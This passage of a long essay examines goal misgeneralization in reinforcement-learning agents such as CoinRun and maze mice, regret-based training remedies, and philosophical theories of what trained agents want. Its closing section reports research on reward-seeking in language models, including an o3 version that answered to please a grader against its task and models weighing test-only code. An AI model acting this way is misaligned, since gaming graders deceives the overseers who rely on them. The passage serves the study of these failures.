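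The theorem shows that training could end with the proxy, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias. A learning method whose bias favours the intended goal might learn it from very few distinguishing levels, while a bias towards the proxy could lead the method to learn that instead.

### Training on the levels with the most to gain

The second theorem replaces the average with regret. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the return it gets. A hypothetical second program, called the adversary, chooses the mixture of levels that makes the current policy's regret as high as possible. The goal of training is then to find the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary, an objective known as minimax expected regret.

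An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret in levels where the cheese is in the corner. The adversary will therefore choose levels where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare they are in the ordinary supply, so the agent's loss there is no longer averaged away. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has no regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.05 of that policy's has a regret of at most 0.05 on every mixture of levels. In the example, the later loss falls from more than 0.45 to at most 0.05.

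If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret is unavoidable, and the guarantee loosens to allow for it. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary's mixture falls short of the worst one.

Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest. Suppose some levels have the coin sealed inside solid rock. Every policy scores 0 there, so an adversary that picks low-scoring levels would keep choosing them, and the agent would learn nothing. Regret in these levels is also 0, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret would avoid them.

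### A few coins out of place

Before anyone had proved these theorems, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on CoinRun levels, varying how often the coin was in a random place. They then counted how often each agent missed the coin but reached the end of new levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the failure further.

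The agents received less correction than the 2 per cent figure suggests. In tests by Armstrong and colleagues, a policy that moves right without looking at the screen touched more than half of the randomly placed coins. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost its reward in fewer than 1 per cent of all training levels. This small difference was enough to change what the agents learned, so either training had a very low tolerance for lost reward or the agents found coin-seeking easy to learn once some levels required it.

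Shah and colleagues moved the coins less far but more often, placing each at random within the last 20 per cent of the level, in steps of 10 per cent. About two thirds of the coins were therefore short of the end. On average over ten training runs, with 1,000 test games each, agents trained this way also collected coins elsewhere in the level. They did not learn to run to the last fifth of the level and then look for a coin, although that would have earned the same reward in training.

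Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze experiment. They trained each agent with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the top right corner, and varied the size of the region between agents. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since heading for the corner was an imperfect way to earn the reward even with smaller regions.

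In another game, training included evidence against the proxy. Shah and colleagues built a grid containing apples, shields and monsters. Each apple earns a point, and each collision with a monster loses a point unless the agent has a shield, which the collision uses up. Shields are worth collecting only while monsters remain. One group of agents trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then played games of 200 steps. In the longer games, they often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples.

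These agents earned points for apples and never for shields, so their training contained the information they needed, but preferring shields rarely lowered their scores. Agents trained on games of 100 steps regularly reached a point where no monsters were left, and they played almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

### From one level in ten to one in 100,000

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games to find out where ordinary training starts to fail. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained some agents with none and others with only those levels. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

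| Game | Usual training level | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish in the same place | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones, so they had not failed to learn the game. A mouse in the corner maze could therefore still learn to run to the corner when 1 per cent of its training levels had the cheese somewhere else. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. The theorem does not explain why the dish needed fewer exceptions than the corner, because that depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

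The same experiment tested two methods that approximate the adversary. At some steps, the first draws new levels from the ordinary supply, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. At other steps, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. The second, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the altered versions in which regret is high.

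Both methods usually increased the share of distinguishing levels that the agent trained on. In the corner maze, every version succeeded when only 1 per cent of the supplied levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10 per cent. The strongest version of ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000.

That version used a separate program to calculate the best possible return for each maze, so the adversary had to estimate only the agent's current return. A designer will seldom have such a program. The more realistic versions also estimate the best possible return, using the highest return the agent has ever got in the level. This estimate can miss exactly the levels that matter. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in some level, its highest and current returns there are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true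 regret may be nearly 1.

In Keys and Chests, chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. ACCEL with the more realistic estimate did worse than ordinary training in this game. The theorem's guarantee is for an ideal adversary, and the practical adversary differed from it enough to reverse the result.

An adversary that only selects levels cannot use a kind of level that never appears in the supply. In the main experiments, the changes ACCEL made to levels could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could do this, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the supply contained no distinguishing levels.

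### What the 2 per cent result says about simple goals

Belrose and Pope attack the counting argument in their essay, the worry that many goals fit the training and few of them are intended. In debating that argument, commenters on the essay disagreed about what the coin result implies about training in general.

One commenter thought the 2 per cent result made this look too pessimistic. An agent could have learned some strange rule that collected the coin in the unusual training levels and nowhere else. A huge number of such rules exist, but they all seem more complicated than "get the coin", which is what the agents learned. The commenter compared this to estimating the bias of a flipped coin after 600 heads in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible estimate is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6, because counting the possible estimates ignores how much more probable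 some are than others.

The same commenter thought the counting argument proves too much, because it would seem to rule out image recognition too, as well as AI assistants that follow instructions in languages that were not in their instruction training. They added, though, that the simplest goal that fits the training data need not be the one people want.

A second commenter replied that one can count the ways of generalizing while weighting each by how strongly neural networks favour it. This commenter thought that, on any reasonable weighting, the unwanted generalizations that do well in training still vastly outweigh the wanted ones.

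Another long reply challenged the use of CoinRun as evidence. It was apparently written by Steven Byrnes, whose comment led the first commenter to lower their rating of the essay. It argued that a system that understands its situation can pursue almost any goal by giving the right answers in training and waiting, so every goal would be compatible with the training, however varied the levels. Such scheming is "way beyond the CoinRun RL policies", so we can learn little from their good behaviour about systems that could do it. The reply also granted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of disaster if such scheming is not a real possibility. The first commenter accepted part of this and said they had been assuming that networks favour rules that are quick to compute, which would count against elaborate deception.

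The experiments support the first commenter on the narrow point that the agents had not learned a strange rule tied to the training levels. Agents trained with a few displaced coins went on to collect coins in new levels, and agents whose coins had always been in the last fifth of the level collected them elsewhere. But the corner maze is a problem for the idea that training finds the simplest rule that fits. When 1 per cent of levels had the cheese outside the corner, "go to the cheese" fitted every level and "go to the corner" did not, yet ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner. The agents trained with cheese in a region of the maze are also a problem for this idea, since they kept using location after it had stopped being a perfect guide.

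Neither result addresses Byrnes's point. Moving the coin changes what earns reward in training, and it works on agents that cannot tell whether they are in training.

### When one behaviour fits several rewards

Training with the coin always at the end doesn't settle what the agent's goal is, much as watching people doesn't settle what they prefer. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Shah and colleagues give the example of Alice, who teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it flights she has chosen. She dislikes stops most, but also night flights and high prices. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night.

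Alice's real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The weights 1, −5 and 2 describe someone who likes expensive night flights. The first three rows of the table show one of the choices the assistant learns from, and the last two show a choice it might face later.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
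| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| Later: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights put Alice's choice first among the three flights, and they also agree on her second example. In each example, the only non-stop flight was expensive and flew at night. Alice took it to avoid a stop, but it looked as if she might also like paying more and flying at night. Given two non-stop flights, the assistant could book her the expensive one at night.

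Langosco and colleagues connect this to a distinction that the computer scientists Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh drew in 2016 between two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. The first is representational. If we double all of Alice's weights, every choice stays the same, so no observation could distinguish the two versions, and the difference does not matter. The second is experimental. Two reward functions would lead to different choices in some cases, but they happen to agree on every case that anyone has observed.

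Experimental uncertainty can be resolved by observing a case where the two candidates disagree. One choice between a cheap and an expensive non-stop flight, both by day, would have ruled out the second set of weights. A level with the coin far from the end would likewise separate the coin agent's possible goals, whether the agent trains on it or is observed on it afterwards. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains given behaviour, whereas the coin agent received the reward and had to learn how to behave. In both problems, the set of cases is too narrow to separate the candidates.

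### Two hypotheses and one human answer

A designer may have new levels but no rewards for them. Armstrong and colleagues devised a method called ACE for this situation. The baselines are their ordinary agent, which touched 59.13 per cent of coins, and a policy that moves right regardless of its observations, which touched 55.50 per cent.

The agent first trains on the usual levels, with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right and receiving no reward, and records what it sees in the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate reward functions, one that is high at the right-hand end of the level and one that is high at the coin.

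ACE can then show a person a high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which candidate is right, which yields one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward, then got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time on 50,000 further levels. Without any human answer, a "prudent" agent that pursued the average of the two candidates got it 65.42 per cent of the time.

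Armstrong and colleagues call the first result a more than four-fold improvement, based on margins over the blind policy of 16.20 points against 3.63. The share of coins collected rose by about a fifth, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of them. Their comparison does not include an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining failure comes from the wrong goal and how much from falling into lava. The agent's behaviour in single levels is better evidence that its goal had changed. In one level where the ordinary agent jumped against the end wall for ever, the ACE agent turned round and went back for the coin.

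The method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it identifies the coin as one of its two candidate goals. That step matters most because a person can choose the intended goal only if it is on the list. With the yellow line, the list would have to include "yellow", "line", "yellow line" and, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, "bright in the green grid", which few people would think to look for. The prudent version does not require that choice, but it needs goals that an agent can pursue together. An agent can often collect a coin on its way to the end of a level, but it cannot go to both the gem and the line if reaching either one ends the game.

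Shah and colleagues discuss the more general strategy of keeping every rule that fits the training and deferring to people when the rules disagree. They point out that a system that acts only when all the rules agree may hardly act at all. If it averages the rules instead, the result depends heavily on each rule's initial weight.

### Who finds the separating cases

All these remedies depend on having levels in which the candidate goals require different behavior. The second theorem's guarantee covers any new mixture of levels from a fixed space. If the program that generates CoinRun levels has no setting for the coin's position, no adversary can move the coin, and the agent can have zero regret in every possible level by running to the right.

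Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once these have been identified, but not that the designers know the proxy in advance. They think simulators and AI models that generate environments make this assumption reasonable in many cases. They also expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries, so the method would improve as the danger grew. For cases where every level available before release is non-distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as training the agent to ask an expert when its situation is unfamiliar.

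Outside games, the condition that training would need to vary is often one that nobody thinks of as variable. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" earn the same approval. When the pandemic comes and she wants video calls, the assistant keeps booking restaurants and tries to persuade her to go. To add a pandemic to the training, a designer in 2018 would have had to pick it out from countless other conditions that had never varied, such as the absence of a major world war or the price of clean water.

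The reward must also be right in the cases that separate the goals. In CoinRun this is easy, because the game registers contact with the coin wherever the coin is. Suppose the programmers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the last column of the level. The mistake would make no difference while the coin was always in that column. Once they moved the coin, the agent would still get the reward for running to the end, so it would learn to ignore the coin. Training on regret would not help, because the adversary would calculate regret from the same faulty reward. The adversary would choose levels in which the agent went for the coin, and training on them would teach the agent to stop.

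## What each view says the coin agent was trained to want

Neander, Millikan and Bergman each have a way of assigning content when a history fits several candidates, but they developed their theories for animals and people. Applying these theories to the coin agent means treating training as a history of selection and extending accounts of signals to cover goals.

### What training varies and what it keeps

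Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, lists what a process of learning or selection needs to set standards of success: a system whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. CoinRun training has all of these. The features are the network's weights, the inputs are pictures of the level, the outputs are moves, and the feedback includes the reward. On Butlin's account, features that training preserves for their effects therefore have functions, as hearts do.

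Persisting because of an effect is not enough to make that effect a function. Butlin repeats an old counterexample, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. Nobody thinks the leak has the function of poisoning people. Butlin accepts learning as a source of functions because, like natural selection, it can build up complex adaptations that let a system bring about outcomes reliably, a reason adapted from the philosopher Nicholas Shea.

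Cumulative selection does not require offspring. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with a puzzle that Richard Dawkins and Neander both used. A lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and opens on one phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second until the whole phrase comes up would take about 10²⁵ years, but leaving each wheel alone once it is right would shorten this to about ten minutes. There is only one lock, and it never reproduces. According to Arthur, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the one before. A network's weights roughly fit this description, because they change a lot while the network performs badly and very little once it performs well.

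Training does not fit the phrase "at random" well, because it calculates which way to push each weight, whereas a mutation is at least as likely to harm as to help. Arthur thinks it does little harm to include such directed searches, and compares them to selective breeding. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss the same difference in language models and conclude that it does not matter to teleosemantics, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This is a good argument that training can set a standard, but the direction of the updates matters to the harder question of which standard it sets.

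CoinRun also has plenty of randomness, because the policy gives each possible move a probability and draws one. The agent therefore tries moves before anything has shown whether they will lead to reward. Other writers say the randomness is in the network's starting weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training as amplifying useful patterns in those weights and weakening the rest. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) adds that a useful feature, once strengthened, can become part of new random combinations, which are the candidates for the next round of training.

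A more serious worry is where the standard of success comes from. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that selection shaped to feed and flee, and that it is less convincing for language models, whose training gets its connection to the world from human raters. Half of this objection doesn't apply to the coin agent, which touches the coin itself, in its own small world, with no rater in between. But touching the coin doesn't benefit the agent the way eating a fly benefits a frog. On the view that success must be good for the system, training therefore gave the agent no goal. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, prefers Shea's standard, which counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the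 behaviour. By that standard, touching the coin is a success whether or not it benefits the agent.

One could instead appeal to the agent's designers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that AI systems are selected at least as much as other artefacts are, because designers choose among ways of building them. They add that, on Shea's theory, learning may be enough without such selection. In CoinRun, the designers intended the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. If they had mistakenly rewarded it for reaching the last column, the intended goal and the rewarded goal would differ.

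### Credit for moves that earn nothing

A system can have a function without having a goal. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Its training compares each answer with the correct label, and its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Its function is to classify images, but Butlin denies that it pursues anything.

Reinforcement learning differs because moves change what happens later and the training takes this into account. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q of how much reward will follow each action a in each state s. After acting, it moves the estimate in the direction of

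R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is slightly less than 1, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best next action. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, the coin is worth 10, γ is 0.999, and each update closes the whole gap. The first time the agent reaches the coin, its last move gets the value 10. The next time, the move before that gets 9.99. Credit works its way back until a step to the right on an empty stretch of floor, which earns nothing, has a high value because of where it leads. The coin agents used a different method, but it also credits early moves for later reward.

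Butlin holds that a system whose outputs persist for this reason has a goal, and that it keeps the goal after training stops. But he warns that his account isn't meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Abel and Ho (2026) do draw that distinction in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They hold that a goal combines flexibly with knowledge of the world, and they cite the experiment in which researchers move the water in a rat's maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal. On Butlin's account, the coin agent has a goal even if its policy consists entirely of habits, so some of the argument over whether it "wants" the coin is about what "wants" means.

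### Three verdicts

| Where content comes from | What the agent was trained to want | What happens when it runs past a moved coin |
|---|---|---|
| What made the response succeed (Millikan, Papineau) | the coin | it fails to get what it wants |
| What the mechanism responds to (Neander) | the right-hand end, or just to keep moving right | it succeeds |
| Several sources, none of them privileged (Bergman) | both | it succeeds in one respect and fails in the other |

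None of these philosophers gave this verdict on CoinRun. The verdicts follow if we extend their theories in the most natural way.

Papineau's reasoning about vervet alarm calls implies that the coin satisfies the agent's goal, since running right persisted through training because it led to the coin. On this view, "goal misgeneralization" is a misnomer, because the agent has the intended goal but pursues it badly. AI researchers usually describe the agent as having learned the wrong goal. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that the reward was correctly specified but the agent learned to go to the end of the level. That description assumes that the cause of the reward does not determine the goal.

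On basic teleosemantics, when the coin moves, the agent has an unsatisfied goal but does not misrepresent where the coin is. The theory leaves out of a state's content any condition that held for every state in the family, which is why the frog's signal does not represent the presence of oxygen. The coin was always on the right in training, so its position is left out too. Mallory's analysis in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* might seem to support a different reading. Mallory argues that an embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents a word, both describes and directs, and that its descriptive content is facts about the contexts in which the word appears. The agent's tendency to go right might likewise combine "the coin is that way" with "go that way". But the analogy fails because each word has its own contexts, while the coin's side never varied.

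Neander's theory covers perception, so applying it to goals means treating whatever steers the agent as its goal. The coin hardly steers it, since Shah's agents scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible. Langosco's agents ran through the passable wall every time they reached it, which is evidence against the wall too. "Keep moving right" describes the agent's behavior better than any object does. The toad's cells responded to a worm-shaped object, but apparently nothing in the picture plays that role for the coin agent's main tendency. Gaps and monsters do trigger its jumps. On this kind of account, the agent could therefore represent hazards and have a direction to travel in, but no destination.

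Bergman allows every content that helps to explain past success, so getting the coin and going right both qualify. Touching the wall probably doesn't, because the level stopped when the agent touched the coin. While the coin stayed at the end, no training level could have made getting it conflict with going right. Abel and Ho make this exact by treating a reward function as notation for a ranking of policies, so two functions that rank policies alike mean the same thing. If every training level has the coin at one spot by the end wall, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for arriving at that spot rank all policies alike. Over those levels they are one goal written in two ways, and there is no further question of which one the agent wants. They become two goals if levels with the coin elsewhere are included. Someone who denies that there is a single answer must still say which levels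 to rank policies over, and the training levels are only one choice.

On Bergman's view, moving the coin does not settle what the agent was trained to want, because a goal's content depends on the agent's training history, which is over before the coin is moved. It does settle the question for Belrose and Pope, who think of a goal as a pattern of behaviour. Once the agent has run past enough coins, they can say that the pattern was to go right.

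### Which cause Sober's test finds

Sober's causal test seems to imply that the agent was trained to want the coin, because the coin caused the reward. If the coin is removed from a training level, the right-running agent gets no reward, but if only the wall behind the coin is removed, it still gets the full reward.

But Sober defined selection for a trait, and the agent's trait was going right. The agent never tended to seek coins, so coin-seeking could not have caused its rewards, and training did not select for it. Going right did cause its success, and training kept it. Both results are correct, because Sober's account of adaptation includes both a trait and the effect that explains why the trait spread. Training selected for going right because going right led to the coin.

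Selected-effect functions are named after the effect, so the function of going right is to get the coin, just as the heart's function is to pump blood. Neander's and Millikan's approaches differ on whether the function of a tendency is also the agent's goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from any ultimate function it has of achieving something by doing so. In these terms, the coin agent's proximate function is to move right and its ultimate function is to touch the coin. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a model's connection to the world in its ultimate functions, and in CoinRun that approach would favour the coin.

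Following Shea, Williams applies a causal test of this kind to the frog. Williams argues that flies, or nutritious things, established the habit of snapping and little black flying things did not, so the frog fails when it catches something that isn't a fly or isn't nutritious. But the flies' dark color mattered too, since the frog would have starved if they had been pale. The argument works better for the coin agent, because the right-hand end contributed to the reward only by being where the coin was.

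### The cause of the reward or the sensitivity of the policy

We already know that the game's program gives the reward for touching the coin and that hiding the coin barely changes what the agent does. More measurements of this kind will not tell us whether a goal's content depends on what caused the reward or on what the policy responds to. Evidence about which description explains more could help.

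"It wants the coin" explains why the agent learned to run right rather than left, while "it wants to go right" predicts its next move. The first description would be much more useful if it also predicted something. Armstrong's ordinary agent did not turn back for a coin behind it, but it had seldom needed to travel left and may not have known how. A fairer experiment would teach an agent to travel left for some unrelated reward, return it to CoinRun, and put the coin behind it. If the agent turned back, without ever having earned a reward from a coin on its left, the coin would be influencing its behaviour. If it kept running right, the coin would explain only how it acquired its habits.

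Millikan could accept the second result without changing her verdict. Her theory never required a toad to learn from its encounters with cardboard, and it lets an animal represent things it cannot detect. But the content it assigns is little help in predicting what the agent will do in a new level, which is usually why people ask what an agent wants.

### What a test after training can show

Testing an agent does not train it further. If the goal is whatever caused past reward, moving the coin can only show whether the agent still achieves it. If the goal depends on what the policy was sensitive to during training, the test is also evidence about the last part of training. The weights no longer change, so anything that affects the policy in a test level would also have affected it at the end of training.

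That inference has a limit, because training never reached the region beyond the end wall. The agents showed a disposition when they ran on into that region, but their training history had not shaped what they did there. A theory of content that relies on history should not apply to that behavior, or should treat it as a side effect.

Philosophers make the same point with Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person, which lightning assembles by accident. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) report Shea's answer that Swampman would have no settled contents at first but could acquire them by learning from feedback. Butlin also thinks that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* states the underlying idea without referring to biology, saying that something means what it has been optimised to reflect.

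Such cases are less fanciful for neural networks. Three networks could have identical weights but different origins. One learned CoinRun from reward. Another learned to copy the first one's moves and was corrected whenever it differed. The third had its weights set at random and matched the others by an extremely unlikely coincidence. All three run past the coin in the same levels. According to Butlin, only the first is an agent, because only its training was sensitive to the consequences of its moves. Neither behavioural tests nor inspecting the weights could tell the three apart, but a record of how they were made could. Engineers can keep that record and even rerun the training, which nobody can do for frogs.

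Looking inside the network still helps with the sensitivity question if researchers change something there and watch the result. Landau and Keren cite a proof that chance matches between a network's activity and outside properties multiply as networks grow, so finding a pattern that correlates with the coin proves little. Williams proposes adjusting a network's internal pattern to match one of two correlated things more closely, then the other, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. He notes that this needs a standard of performance, which he takes from the training history. For the coin agent, researchers would have to choose between counting coins and measuring distance travelled. The experiment could show which internal pattern helps the agent collect coins, but not whether coins are the right thing to measure.

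### Whether inductive bias belongs to the history

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents developed different preferences although only the random seed varied. If history means the design of the levels and the reward rule, then something outside history influenced what those agents pursued. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves more generally that when training is ambiguous between two sufficiently different objectives, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere, but the proof doesn't establish which objective the agent will learn.

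The supply of mutations has a comparable influence on evolution. Selection could not preserve a fly detector in a frog lineage that never produced one. That lack helps explain why frogs have the detector they have, but it gave the detector no function. By analogy, inductive bias would determine which tendencies appear, and reward would give functions to those it kept. An agent that found the yellow line by its brightness in the green grid got its reward by responding to that brightness, so on Neander's view it was selected for that response, even if the response first arose by accident.

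The difference between mutation and training weakens the analogy, though Goldstein and Levinstein thought it harmless. Mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, so a biologist can separate the supply of variants from the selection among them. A weight update combines the two, because its direction depends on the reward and its size depends partly on how the network is built. If shape gains value faster than colour from the same rewards, as in Brown and Young's model, this can be described either as selection favouring shape or as a biased supply with no selection between shape and colour.

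Sober's test supports the second description if the reward would have been the same either way. An agent that sought the red cross by its colour would have earned as much as one that sought it by its shape. So a full explanation of the agent must mention the bias as part of its causal history, but the bias does not make shape the correct thing to pursue. Researchers can measure how much the bias influences the agents' preferences by keeping the levels and rewards fixed while changing the network, the seed or the learning method. Any resulting differences in preferences did not come from the levels or the reward rule.

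### What a weight update records

Natural selection acts on a frog's genes through the overall result of a lifetime of snapping. Training adjusts a network after each batch of moves, and the change to each weight depends on what the agent saw when it made them. Training might therefore leave a more detailed record than survival does, and a toy agent shows how detailed that record is.

Suppose the agent either moves right or stands still. It computes a score, a + b × coin, where "coin" is 1 when the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and moves right with probability 1 / (1 + e^−score). Both weights start at 0, so the probability starts at one half. After a move to the right, a standard training rule changes each weight by

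learning rate × (reward beyond what was expected) × (1 − probability of the move) × (that weight's input)

Suppose a successful run has 100 moves to the right, with the coin in view for the last 20. The learning rate is 0.01, and each move is credited with a surplus reward of 1. If we add up the changes before applying them, a gains 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, and b gains 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1. The agent now moves right 62 per cent of the time when no coin is in view and 65 per cent of the time when one is. Every successful run had both a coin and many moves to the right, but a grew more than b because the coin was in view for only part of the run.

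The agent could also have a weight for the end wall, which comes into view with the coin. If the wall's input is also 1, its weight gains the same amount as the coin's, and the finer record does not separate them. If the wall is more conspicuous and its input is 2, its weight gains 0.2 and adds 0.4 to the score, four times the coin's 0.1, although the wall did nothing to earn the reward. The rule increases the weight of every feature present during a rewarded move, in proportion to its input, whether or not that feature brought the reward.

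The weights therefore record more than survival, and the detail they add is about which features the agent was sensitive to. This gives the Neander-style view some support, since the training history distinguishes one feature from another through the agent's responses. A defender of the Millikan-style view can point to the surplus reward, which multiplies every update and which only the coin supplied. Real networks have far more weights and messier inputs, so it would be worth saving the weights at intervals during CoinRun training and testing each version with the coin hidden. This could show that an agent relied on the coin early in training and later stopped, which neither its final weights nor its total reward would reveal.

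### One object and two places

The ambiguity matters less for the frog, because its tongue goes to the same fly whichever content its signal has. But once someone moves the coin, the coin agent has to go either to the coin or to its old location.

Views that combine several features into one content have trouble with CoinRun. Martínez looks for whatever keeps the features together, which for flies is reproduction. In CoinRun it is a few lines of the program that generates levels, and the resulting kind would be something like "end of a level with a coin at it". An agent that reaches an end without a coin has then reached a defective member of that kind, or no member at all. Artiga picks the property that best explains the others, but neither the coin nor the end of the level explains the other. The level generator explains both, but it is not a plausible candidate for what the agent wants.

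The yellow line case is closer to the frog case, because a single object has both the colour and the shape. But the views don't divide over it as they do over flies. If the game checks only whether the mouse has reached the target's square, as such games commonly do, neither yellowness nor being a line caused the reward, and a blue target would have produced the same reward. The property that corresponds to being food is being the target. The success-based view therefore gives no answer when the mouse meets a yellow gem and a red line, because neither is the target until a programmer makes it so, whereas a new insect's power to nourish a frog doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

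## Whether a language model aims at the task or at its grader's approval

A programmer chose the yellow line as the mouse's target, and someone else also decides whether a language model has succeeded. The model first learns to predict text. Its developers then give it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores each attempt, with the score used as the reward. The grader can be a set of automatic tests or another model that reads the answer.

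Good work usually leads to the grader's approval, and approval leads to reward. These are links in one causal chain, like the worm and its image on the toad's retina, though the question here is what the model aims at, not what it perceives. A model that aims to repair a program and one that aims to satisfy the grader will nearly always write the same code. They behave differently only when the grader makes a mistake, for example by accepting a program that doesn't work.

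Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compare this case to the coin agent. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They count something as a belief only if the model acts on it, so recall alone is not enough.

Reward-seeking is different from reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that spins in circles because this scores well. The agent is reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, since it has no concept of a grader. Another model might consider writing code that passes only the known tests, then decide against it because a grader would probably notice. This model is reward-seeking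 even though it does not hack its reward, and its code looks the same as that of a model that simply solves the problem.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is aiming for the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 model that was asked to pick a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered "4". But a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so Højmark and colleagues wanted a test that did not rely on written reasoning.

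Their test changes what the model believes and keeps the task the same. A model that aims at its grader's approval has to rely on some belief about what the grader likes, so its behaviour should change when that belief changes. A model that aims at the task has no reason to behave differently. Researchers could not test the coin agent this way, because it had no beliefs about graders to change.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model further on invented news articles, memos and academic papers that treat a false claim as true, with about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents describe what someone prefers and never how a model behaves, so they give the model no behaviour to copy.

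Changing only a model's belief about what its grader likes is not enough to show whether the model aims at the grader's approval. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to write them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions.

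The researchers therefore train two copies of each model on opposite pairs of claims. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy writes comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does.

| What guides the model's choice | Grader likes comprehensions, users like loops | Grader likes loops, users like comprehensions | Grader gap |
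|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | comprehensions | loops | positive |
| The users' wishes | loops | comprehensions | negative |
| A fixed habit | no change | no change | zero |

A model with a fixed habit is like the coin agent that always goes right. So a gap of zero does not show that a model aims at the task, since the model may have learned a routine that happened to earn reward.

### Later versions sided more with the grader

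Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control. With three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions, they needed 36 copies of each version.

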